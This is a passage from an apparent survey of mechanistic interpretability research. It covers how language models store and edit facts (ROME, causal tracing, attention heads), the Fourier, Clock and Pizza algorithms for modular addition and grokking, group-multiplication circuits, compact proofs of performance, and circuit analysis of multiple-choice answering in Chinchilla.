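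### Editing a fact in one layer

Meng and colleagues then tested their hypothesis by trying to rewrite facts in the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one matrix in one MLP. An MLP's first matrix turns the residual stream into neuron activations, and its second matrix, $W$, turns those activations into the output. The team treated $W$ as a memory that returns a value $v$ when given a key $k$, so that $Wk \approx v$ for every stored pair.

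To move the Space Needle to Paris, the experimenter needs a new pair. The key $k_*$ is the vector of neuron activations at the last subject token, averaged over 50 random lead-in texts. The value $v_*$ is an output vector, found by optimisation, that makes the model answer "Paris". The edited matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ records how keys typically vary in Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key, the added term shrinks as that key becomes less similar to $k_*$, and $C$ sets the measure of similarity so as to disturb the other stored pairs as little as possible.

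The team tested the method on a collection of false statements called CounterFact. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The edit should also work when the prompt is reworded, and it should not change the model's answers about similar subjects.

| Method, in GPT-2 XL | Edit succeeds | Succeeds when reworded | Similar subjects still right |
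|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing selected "knowledge neurons" | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

The last method, which other researchers had developed for a different kind of language model, picks out individual neurons that seem to hold a fact, but it barely changed GPT-2 XL's answers. ROME treats the whole matrix as one memory, so researchers can use it without knowing what any neuron does.

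ROME's edits carried over best to new wordings when Meng and colleagues made them at the last subject token and around layer 18, close to the site they had found by tracing. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. The model seems to store facts in one direction only, since changing the answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" requires a separate edit.

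### Tracing does not predict where to edit

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layers identified by tracing match the layers where editing works for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. ROME and its successor edit this model between layers 4 and 9, but for many facts the tracing effect peaked outside that range, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. Editing between layers 4 and 9 worked on those facts too.

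The researchers scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The layer edited accounted for 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the fact's tracing effect at that layer raised this to 94.8%.

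These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain, and the last layer's lower scores probably account for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with reworded prompts, similar subjects, a second set of facts, GPT-2 XL and other editing methods.

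They also tried editing tasks that were closer to causal tracing than inserting a false fact: erasing a true fact, strengthening it, or training the model to give the right answer even when the subject was noisy. The last of these has the same kind of input and the same goal as causal tracing. Even so, tracing explained at most about 3% more of the variance in edit success than the choice of layer alone.

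This means that a trace doesn't show which layer to edit for a given fact, and a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was in that layer before, although researchers had made both inferences. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, success at layer 18 wasn't strong evidence that the original fact was there. Other researchers have suggested that ROME may just add a "loud" new fact that drowns out the old one.

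The tracing results still hold as a description of where a model's activations carry information about the subject while it processes a prompt, but this is separate from the question of which weights to change. Hase and colleagues accept that early and middle MLPs play a special role at the last subject token, and that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. They reject tracing only as a guide to which layer to edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a language model that isn't a transformer, cites their result as a further reason to test edits across layers.

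### Three steps through the sublayers

Causal tracing shows where information is present, but not how the model selects the right attribute of a subject. The Space Needle, for example, is a tower, a tourist attraction and a product of the 1960s. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies how the model makes this selection, using about 1,200 facts for each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

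They introduced attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another by setting the attention scores between them to minus infinity, so that the resulting weights are zero. They stopped the final token from attending to the subject in all heads and in several neighbouring layers at once (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J). In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, cut it by 35–45%, and did so at earlier layers. The final token therefore seems to collect the relation first and the subject afterwards, whichever comes first in the sentence.

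Further experiments on each sublayer led the team to a three-step account:

1. Early MLPs enrich the last subject token with many attributes of the subject.
2. Attention carries the relation to the final token.
3. Attention in the upper layers extracts the requested attribute from the subject and writes it at the final token.

To measure enrichment, the team converted the stream at the last subject token into scores for words and took the top 50. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "armor". The team then calculated the share of these words that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs reduced it by about 88%, while zeroing attention sublayers reduced it by less than 30%. This places some of the storage of facts in earlier layers than Meng and colleagues had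 emphasised.

For the third step, the team checked whether the top-scoring word in a sublayer's output at the final token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention sublayer met this test for 68.2% of the prompts, while at least one MLP sublayer did for only 31.3%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure to 30.2%. Just before the attention sublayers extracted the answer, it ranked about 1,000th on average among the words represented at the subject, so these sublayers do more than pass on the subject's most prominent property.

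Some attention heads, not just MLPs, also seem to store facts. Geva and colleagues looked at cases where attention extracted the answer. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose weights alone map one of the subject's tokens to the answer. These figures are approximate because the test feeds the head the plain vectors of the subject's tokens, while in a real run the head receives the enriched ones.

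Under this account, nearly a third of the prompts have no visible extraction by attention. Converting intermediate activations into words is also less reliable in early layers, where the enrichment begins. And blocking a connection may not stop all the information, because some of it may have reached other positions earlier.

### Heads that each supply part of the answer

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) looked at individual heads and found that the third step is less tidy than a database query, in which the relation determines which attribute a head fetches. They mainly used Pythia-2.8b, the model in which Variengien and Winsor had found that the parts responsible for an answer changed from city to city.

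Their method relies on the fact that a head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to. Leaving out the model's final rescaling, a head's direct contribution to the score of answer $a$ is

$$\sum_t \alpha_t \, x_t W_{VO}\, u_a$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention from the final token to token $t$, $x_t$ is the stream there, $W_{VO}$ is the matrix the head applies before writing its output, and $u_a$ is the vector that the model uses to score $a$. The researchers split this sum into the part from the subject's tokens and the part from the relation's tokens. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four sources of the answer:

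| Source | Attends mainly to | What it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | The subject | Facts about the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome |
| Relation heads | The relation | Many countries, such as Italy and Spain |
| Mixed heads | Both | Many countries, with Italy favoured |
| MLPs at the final token | (No attention) | Many countries, without favouring Italy |

Most of these sources can't give the answer alone. Rome fits the subject and Spain fits the relation, but only Italy gets support from both. The researchers call this additive, and illustrate it with a program that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. It starts at −1.5, adds 1 if the number is even and adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. The total is positive only when both are true, so the program identifies multiples of 6 without testing for divisibility by 6 directly.

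Subject heads are the clearest evidence that the model doesn't simply run a query. One head retrieves "basketball" from "Michael Jordan" even when the prompt asks for his country, and the model still answers correctly because its other parts outweigh that head. The relation can still affect such a head indirectly by changing where it attends. Relation heads increase the scores of much the same cities whichever country's capital the prompt asks for.

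Measuring a logit difference, such as the score for "Italy" minus the score for "Spain", would have largely hidden the relation heads. Chughtai and colleagues criticise the study of name completion in GPT-2 small for using this kind of measure.

The boundaries between the types of head are partly a matter of convention. A head is a subject head if its contribution from the subject is more than ten times its contribution from the relation, a relation head if the reverse is true, and a mixed head otherwise. The team used a small set of hand-written prompts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten predictions. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

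The head-level account explains why wrong but related answers score highly, which a layer-level account could not. But it starts from a subject token that already contains many facts, so how the early MLPs put them there remained unexplained.

### Athletes and their sports, neuron by neuron

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain that step in terms of neurons. They expected this to be hard because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron serves many features. Superposition seemed likely in factual recall because there are always more facts to learn and a model benefits from compressing them. Most successful circuit studies had dealt with behaviours that depend on a few important parts, and the team wanted to study one that depends on many.

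The Google DeepMind team chose a narrow task. Pythia-2.8b had to complete prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with baseball, basketball or American football for about 1,500 athletes. Many people share a first name or surname, so the model can't determine the sport from "Michael" or "Jordan" alone and has to look up the full name.

The researchers found that early attention layers bring the parts of the name together at its last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then perform the lookup, gradually turning the combined name into a vector from which a fixed linear projection can recover the sport. To test the lookup in isolation from the rest of the model, the researchers fed the sum of the name's token vectors into those five MLPs alone. The result was correct for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

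They had reduced the problem to five MLPs, one kind of input and three possible answers, and could inspect every weight. They still couldn't say how the MLPs look up the sport. No single layer performed the lookup, and no small group of neurons stood out. Later layers must build on what earlier ones compute, because cutting the connections between the five layers broke the recall. This rules out the simpler explanation that each layer adds its own independent evidence about the sport, much as Chughtai and colleagues' heads do.

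The failure may be due to the task as much as to the methods. A network that has learned a rule, such as addition, should have intermediate steps that correspond to parts of the rule, but no rule connects an athlete's name to a sport. A network could scramble each name into an arbitrary code and then look up the code, in which case its intermediate values would have no meaning to discover. The team also trained toy models to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels. They knew all the data for these models and could generate as much as they liked, but the models were no easier to interpret. The team later explained that they had left these experiments out of their write-up because all the results were negative.

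Nanda and colleagues concluded that researchers should probably treat these early layers as a single unit, which they call a multi-token embedding. Every language model begins with a table that assigns a vector to each token, and researchers don't ask how its entries were computed. They could likewise assume that the first 10–20% of the layers turn "Michael Jordan" into a vector with his attributes, and study how later layers use it. The team notes that one could call an entire language model a lookup table, but that this would explain nothing. Their proposal is more useful because it covers a limited set of inputs, the names of things the model has learned facts about.

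They couldn't rule out having missed some structure in the MLPs, and they were extrapolating from athletes to facts in general. They expected the account to fit simple questions about a named thing better than questions that require several facts in sequence. They still counted the result as evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering a whole model. They thought most of the computation that matters in practice happens in later layers, which researchers may be able to understand without knowing how the model looked up its facts.

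### Where later work places the facts

How MLPs and attention share the work of factual recall may depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs play a key role in GPT-type models, but reports that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, facts are concentrated more in the attention sublayers. Geva and colleagues had found that attention weights play a smaller role in storing facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Before applying the multi-token embedding to Qwen, a researcher would therefore have to check that its early MLPs do the lookup.

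*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) claims to have found single neurons that matter for particular subjects. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one person. For each subject, the method runs many prompts about it, records every MLP neuron at the last token of the subject's name, and picks the neuron whose response is most stable across the prompts. Suppressing this neuron made the model lose facts about that subject in particular. Activating it was often enough to make the model recall facts about the subject, and activating more neurons helped only marginally.

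This result is more optimistic than that of Nanda and colleagues, who found no neurons that stood out, but the two studies addressed different questions. An entity cell, as the paper calls such a neuron, is a point of access to the model's knowledge about a subject. Finding it doesn't explain how earlier weights recognise the name or how later ones produce each fact. The problem Hase and colleagues identified also applies, because being able to change an answer at one place doesn't show that the model stores the fact there. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) presents a view that is hard to reconcile with one decisive neuron per subject.

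*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses features as the unit of explanation to describe how a single MLP could recall a fact. The MLP combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for the basketball player, and that feature's outgoing weights add other features, such as playing basketball. The illustration gives each feature its own neuron, but the paper argues that superposition doesn't undermine the mechanism, because a feature spread over many neurons still has a definite effect through the weights. This is an idealised case, however, and in Pythia-2.8b, recalling an athlete's sport took five interacting layers.

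Instead of dissecting the lookup in a trained model, researchers can build one. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) construct MLPs that store chosen facts, but they write that it is still unclear how trained models store facts. Trained models may use a different method from the constructed MLPs. A more direct test would be to search Pythia-2.8b for entity cells that correspond to individual athletes. If suppressing one neuron removed the model's recall of one athlete's sport and left its recall of other athletes' sports intact, researchers would at least have a place to start inside the five layers.

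## Modular addition, explained almost exactly

Addition follows a rule, unlike the matching of athletes to their sports. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, down to what most of its neurons compute. The model's task is to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

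The transformer has one layer, four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and about 227,000 parameters. It takes $a$, $b$ and an equals sign as input and scores each of the 113 possible answers. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so the team could train the model on 30% of them and test it on all the others.

### Addition as rotation

Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 around a clock face. Moving the hand 100 steps and then another 50 leaves it at 37, because 113 steps make a full turn. The model does this on several clocks at once, each with a different step size. On the clock with frequency $k$, one step is $k/113$ of a turn, or an angle of $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The team's main model uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and works in three stages:

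1. The embedding table converts $a$ into its position on each clock, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two positions. If $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$ are the two angles, the cosine and sine of their sum are

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

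3. The output weights compare the combined position with that of each candidate answer $c$ and add up the results, with a weight $\alpha_k$ for each clock:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

For 100 + 50 on the clock with frequency 14, the number 100 lands at 1,400/113 turns, which is 12 full turns and 44/113 of another. The number 50 lands at 22/113 of a turn, so together they reach 66/113. The candidate 37 lands at 518/113 turns, which is 4 full turns and 66/113 of another. The two positions are the same, so the cosine is 1, and the same happens on the other four clocks. The table gives the cosines for 37 and three wrong answers.

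| Frequency | 37 | 38 | 45 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Sum | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Because 113 is prime, only the right answer gives a cosine of exactly 1 on every clock, but some wrong answers come very close on a single clock. At frequency 14, the answer 45 scores 0.998, because it is eight away from the right answer and eight steps of 14/113 of a turn fall just short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same answer is almost opposite the right one. If the cosines from all five clocks are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

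### Evidence from weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues found this procedure by noticing that almost everything in the model was periodic. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, six were appreciably strong in the embedding table, and later parts of the model used five of those.

The second stage requires multiplication, which an attention head can do because it multiplies each value by an attention weight. In this model, the weight that each head gives to $a$ is a wave in $a$ and $b$, and a formula with one frequency explains 98–99% of its variance. Two heads multiply this wave by a number's clock position, which produces the required products for one frequency each. The MLP supplies the products for the other frequencies. The remaining two heads together pass on all five frequencies unmultiplied, which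 the team suspects makes up for small embeddings.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sine and cosine of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. The team fitted these formulas to the neurons' outputs, which is a weaker result than deriving them from the weights. The output weights consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies.

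A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the model's roughly 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of inputs and possible answer. The ablations are stronger evidence because they test whether the unexplained 5% improves the model's predictions. The table gives the model's test loss, where lower is better and assigning equal probability to every answer would give 4.73.

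| Change to the model | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the scores with the sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output weights read from the MLP | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The simplified modular addition model does better than the original, so the parts that the explanation omits are mostly noise. By comparison, the 26 heads of the name-completion circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference.

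The formulas fit 79 neurons less well or not at all, and the explanation leaves out the part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP. Removing that part leaves accuracy unchanged but triples or quadruples the very small loss. Four more models of the same design used three or four frequencies each, in different combinations, and the explanation fit them about as well. The fit was looser in some other models. The formula explained only 64% of the variance in the scores in one model trained on 80% of the pairs, and 84–92% in five two-layer models.

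### Following the circuit through training

These models show grokking, meaning they memorise their training examples early and only much later start to answer new ones correctly. The main model got nearly all its training examples right within about 1,400 passes through the data, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until around pass 10,000.

Knowing the final algorithm let the team track how the model changed during training. They measured restricted loss, which is the loss using only the five key frequencies, and excluded loss, which is the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed. Removing five frequencies should have little effect on a model that only memorises, because memorised answers are spread over all frequencies.

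| Phase | Passes | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall; accuracy on new pairs barely moved |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The weights shrank sharply and accuracy on new pairs jumped |

The model therefore built its general method gradually, well before its test results improved. The results improved suddenly when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers that had been interfering. Without weight decay or another suitable penalty, the models never grokked.

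These measures are hard to use as a warning of new abilities, because the team had to analyse the finished model to learn which frequencies to track and could not predict when the jump would come. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) instead uses the Fourier account before training. It restricts the architecture to give the model less freedom to memorise, aiming to skip the long first phase.

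### A second algorithm for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that small changes to the model can produce a different algorithm. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and compared one with ordinary attention to one that gave every position the same fixed weight. Both models placed the numbers on circles. The model with ordinary attention behaved as Nanda and colleagues had described, following a procedure that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

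With fixed attention, the heads can't multiply one number's wave by the other's. That model averages the two positions instead. The midpoint between $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The model has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, much like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of topping is on. It can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and the MLP's neurons can easily compute absolute values. The resulting score for each circle is approximately

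$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The first factor, which doesn't appear in the Clock's formula, makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The model compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle left in its embeddings, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six.

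After isolating single circles in the model with fixed attention, the team compared both formulas with the model's scores. The Pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. A formula for the wrong algorithm can explain that much because both algorithms give high scores to the same answers. A figure like the 64% in Nanda and colleagues' weakest case is therefore poor evidence for a particular algorithm. The factor that depends on $a-b$ is a better test because only one of the two formulas includes it.

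Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. The models switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention strengthened, and wider models needed stronger attention to switch. But many of the models used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular embeddings by the team's strict standard, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. The team left the rest to future work, including some whose embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves instead of circles.

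Later researchers have questioned how different the two algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders after division by several smaller ones. For example, any number below 15 is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. The number 59 is prime, so exact remainders won't work. But a group of neurons with frequency 15 responds to numbers about 59/15 = 3.93 apart, which roughly gives the remainder after division by 4. Combining several such groups leaves only one answer. The paper finds this pattern in a Clock model and in one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza models.

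*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also re-examines these architectures, and describes them only as "claimed to learn" Clocks and Pizzas. A coarse enough description can cover both algorithms, just as a description by classes of heads covered name completion in models whose individual heads differed. The finer description is still needed to predict which sums a weakened Pizza model will get wrong.

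### Two accounts of combining permutations

A second dispute concerns a more general task. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, subject to a few conditions. Addition modulo 113 is one example. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements (permutations) means doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for every finite group. It gives each element $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining elements:

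$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$$

The score for a candidate $c$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. If $c$ is the right answer, $abc^{-1}$ changes nothing and its matrix is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. For addition modulo 113, the matrix for $a$ is a rotation by $w_k a$ and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the Fourier account is a special case of this one.

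Chughtai and colleagues tested this on a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained on $S_5$. Two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. The matrices in one set are 1 × 1 and record only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. Those in the other set are 4 × 4. Using only these two sets reduced the loss by 70%. But in the neurons assigned to the 4 × 4 matrices, 12% of the variance remained unexplained, and the product $\rho(ab)$ accounted for only 11%. The other terms depended on $a$ or $b$ alone, and removing them did not harm performance. The researchers suspected that the unexplained 12% was a by-product of multiplying with such simple neurons.

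Fifty networks trained on $S_5$ from different random starting points did not all learn the same matrices, or even the same number of sets. The team concluded that the general method recurs across networks but the particular circuits do not, so fully analyzing one network is not enough to describe the others.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up for $S_5$ and reached a different conclusion. In their account, most neurons check simple facts about the combined permutation, such as whether it puts a certain object in a certain position, and no neuron multiplies matrices.

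Suppose a neuron checks whether an object ends up in position 5. The first rearrangement moves the object to some middle position, and the second moves exactly one middle position to position 5. The object reaches position 5 if these two middle positions are the same. The neuron assigns the five middle positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one rearrangement and the opposite values for the other, then adds the two. The total is zero if the positions match and positive or negative if they don't. Since the neuron outputs zero for negative totals, a second neuron with reversed signs has to cover those cases. Checks for all 25 combinations of object and position together identify every permutation in $S_5$.

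The first steps of the two accounts are hard to tell apart. Any quantity that depends only on where a permutation sends one object can be written using the 4 × 4 matrices and a constant. Neurons that store such quantities therefore also fit the matrix account, so its close fit to the embeddings doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices. The accounts differ on the middle step, which is also where Chughtai and colleagues left some variance unexplained.

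Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron takes only a few distinct values, as their account predicts. They also tested the circuit with causal experiments modelled on those of Geiger and colleagues. They write that it took extensive effort to understand why the two teams disagreed. Both teams could inspect every weight of a tiny network that solves a well-understood problem, so their disagreement is a reason for caution about detailed explanations of larger models, where researchers can check much less.

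Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to combine the two accounts in a single circuit and to verify it with proofs about the networks' performance. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) still uses the task, with the model and training procedure from Stander and colleagues, and aims to calculate before training begins where it will end. It adds three tasks built from the same rule, including $aba^{-1}$ and $a^{-1}b^{-1}ab$.

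### Grading an explanation by the proof it allows

Wu and colleagues used a proof method that tests explanations more strictly than explained variance does. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes this method, which turns an explanation into a proof that a model's accuracy is at least some number $b$. Running the model on every possible input also proves a bound and requires no understanding of the model. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof while keeping $b$ close to the true accuracy.

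Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest usually gets most of the attention. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of cases.

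Each proof combines a program that calculates $b$ from the weights with a mathematical argument that $b$ cannot exceed the true accuracy. The team measures the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The proof assumes that any part of the model the explanation doesn't cover takes the value that reduces accuracy most. Every error in the explanation therefore lowers the bound, whereas causal scrubbing or ordinary ablation can miss an error if the replacement values happen to be harmless.

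The team wrote 102 proof strategies. One runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. Another, the cubic proof, uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the number of tokens rather than the fourth power. The other 100 strategies also use what the team learned about how the head attends to avoid checking every set of three numbers.

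| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proven |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | About 2 million | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds, and some of the most compact strategies proved almost nothing. The team also compared models using proofs of similar length that assume the head's attention depends only on the size of each number. The bounds were generally tighter for models that fit this assumption better, but even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, how well the assumption held explained only 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which assesses methods for judging explanations in this field, treats compact proofs as a way to measure accuracy and simplicity together.

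A weak bound can also result from a clumsy proof. The refinement in the table doubled the proven accuracy with almost no extra computation. It avoids combining worst cases for two parts of the model when those cases can't occur together. This requires understanding that some parts of the model vary little from one input to another, but it doesn't change the description of the head as attending to large numbers and copying them.

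The main obstacle is the accumulation of small unexplained errors. The head's attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices. The product is almost exactly the simple pattern that the explanation describes, so Gross and colleagues could approximate it with little error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became useless. In the real model, the errors mostly don't reinforce one another. Gross and colleagues don't know a short reason why, and they suspect that often there is none.

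This gets worse quickly with depth. If each of three factors may be 10% too large, their product may be 33% too large. With 80 factors, the number of layers in Llama 2 70B, the product could be more than 2,000 times too large.

### What a proof about a language model would need

Gross and colleagues propose replacing the worst case with a typical case that treats unexplained errors as unrelated unless there is evidence otherwise. The bound would then be a well-founded estimate rather than a guarantee. That may be enough for grading explanations, but a developer who wants to rule out rare failures would lose the main advantage of a proof.

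Proofs would also have to cover MLPs and the rescaling steps between layers, which the models in this study lack, and they would have to be far shorter. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ possible four-token prompts. A method whose number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size would still have to check more than 100 trillion.

Proofs about parts of a model that work like lookup tables may be impossible to shorten. Even for the models that find the largest number, the team couldn't substantially shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. Stored facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, could be much harder, because researchers know of no rule that would replace checking them one by one.

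Researchers would also need a precise statement of what the model should do. Addition has one right answer for every input, while most prompts have many acceptable continuations. The method can be adapted to bound a model's average prediction error instead of its accuracy, but researchers would still have to specify which texts to average over. A narrow task such as name completion avoids much of this problem, because its templates define both the prompts and the right answers.

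Finally, finding the explanation took Nanda and colleagues a great deal of manual work, even for one layer and one task. They recognised the sines and cosines because mathematicians had long known how to describe addition that way. They consider automated analysis necessary for larger models, which contain many more circuits and use them for harder tasks.

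## Attention heads in larger models: multiple-choice answers and automated search

Researchers explained name completion using 26 of a model's 144 heads. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 language model, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads.

They chose multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Each prompt lists four answers, labelled (A) to (D), and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. The model has to know which answer is right and then find the letter that goes with it. The team studied only how it finds the letter, which smaller versions of Chinchilla can't do:

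| Chinchilla version | Accuracy when choosing a letter | Accuracy when scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would give 25%. The 7-billion-parameter version has some of the knowledge but can't use it to choose the right letter, and on artificial questions that require no knowledge, only the largest version beat chance. Researchers therefore can't study this behaviour in a small Chinchilla. The team suspects the ability appears only at large scale because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, rather than because choosing the letter is difficult.

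### Finding the heads that choose the letter

Patching every head and MLP in turn would have taken thousands of runs per pair of prompts. The team avoided most of them by using the fact that the final scores are a sum. If $f(p)$ is a part's output at the last token of prompt $p$, $r$ is the root mean square of the final residual stream, and $W_U^{ABCD}$ is the section of the output matrix that scores the four letters, the part's direct contribution to those scores is

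$$\Delta(p) = \frac{1}{r}\,W_U^{ABCD} f(p)$$

Subtracting the average over the four letters shows how much the part favours the right one. A single ordinary run gives this figure for every part of the model. When the figures were averaged over 128 prompts on six topics that Chinchilla handles well, 45 parts (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. The subtraction hides any part that raises all four letters equally, so the account doesn't cover what makes the model answer with a letter.

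Lieberum and colleagues then pasted the outputs of all 45 parts from one prompt into another with a different right answer. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first prompt's letter. They sorted the heads by where they attend from the last token, though the boundaries between the groups aren't sharp:

| Class | Attends mainly to | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-letter | The label of the right answer | Copies that letter to the output |
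| Uniform | All four labels about equally | Unclear |
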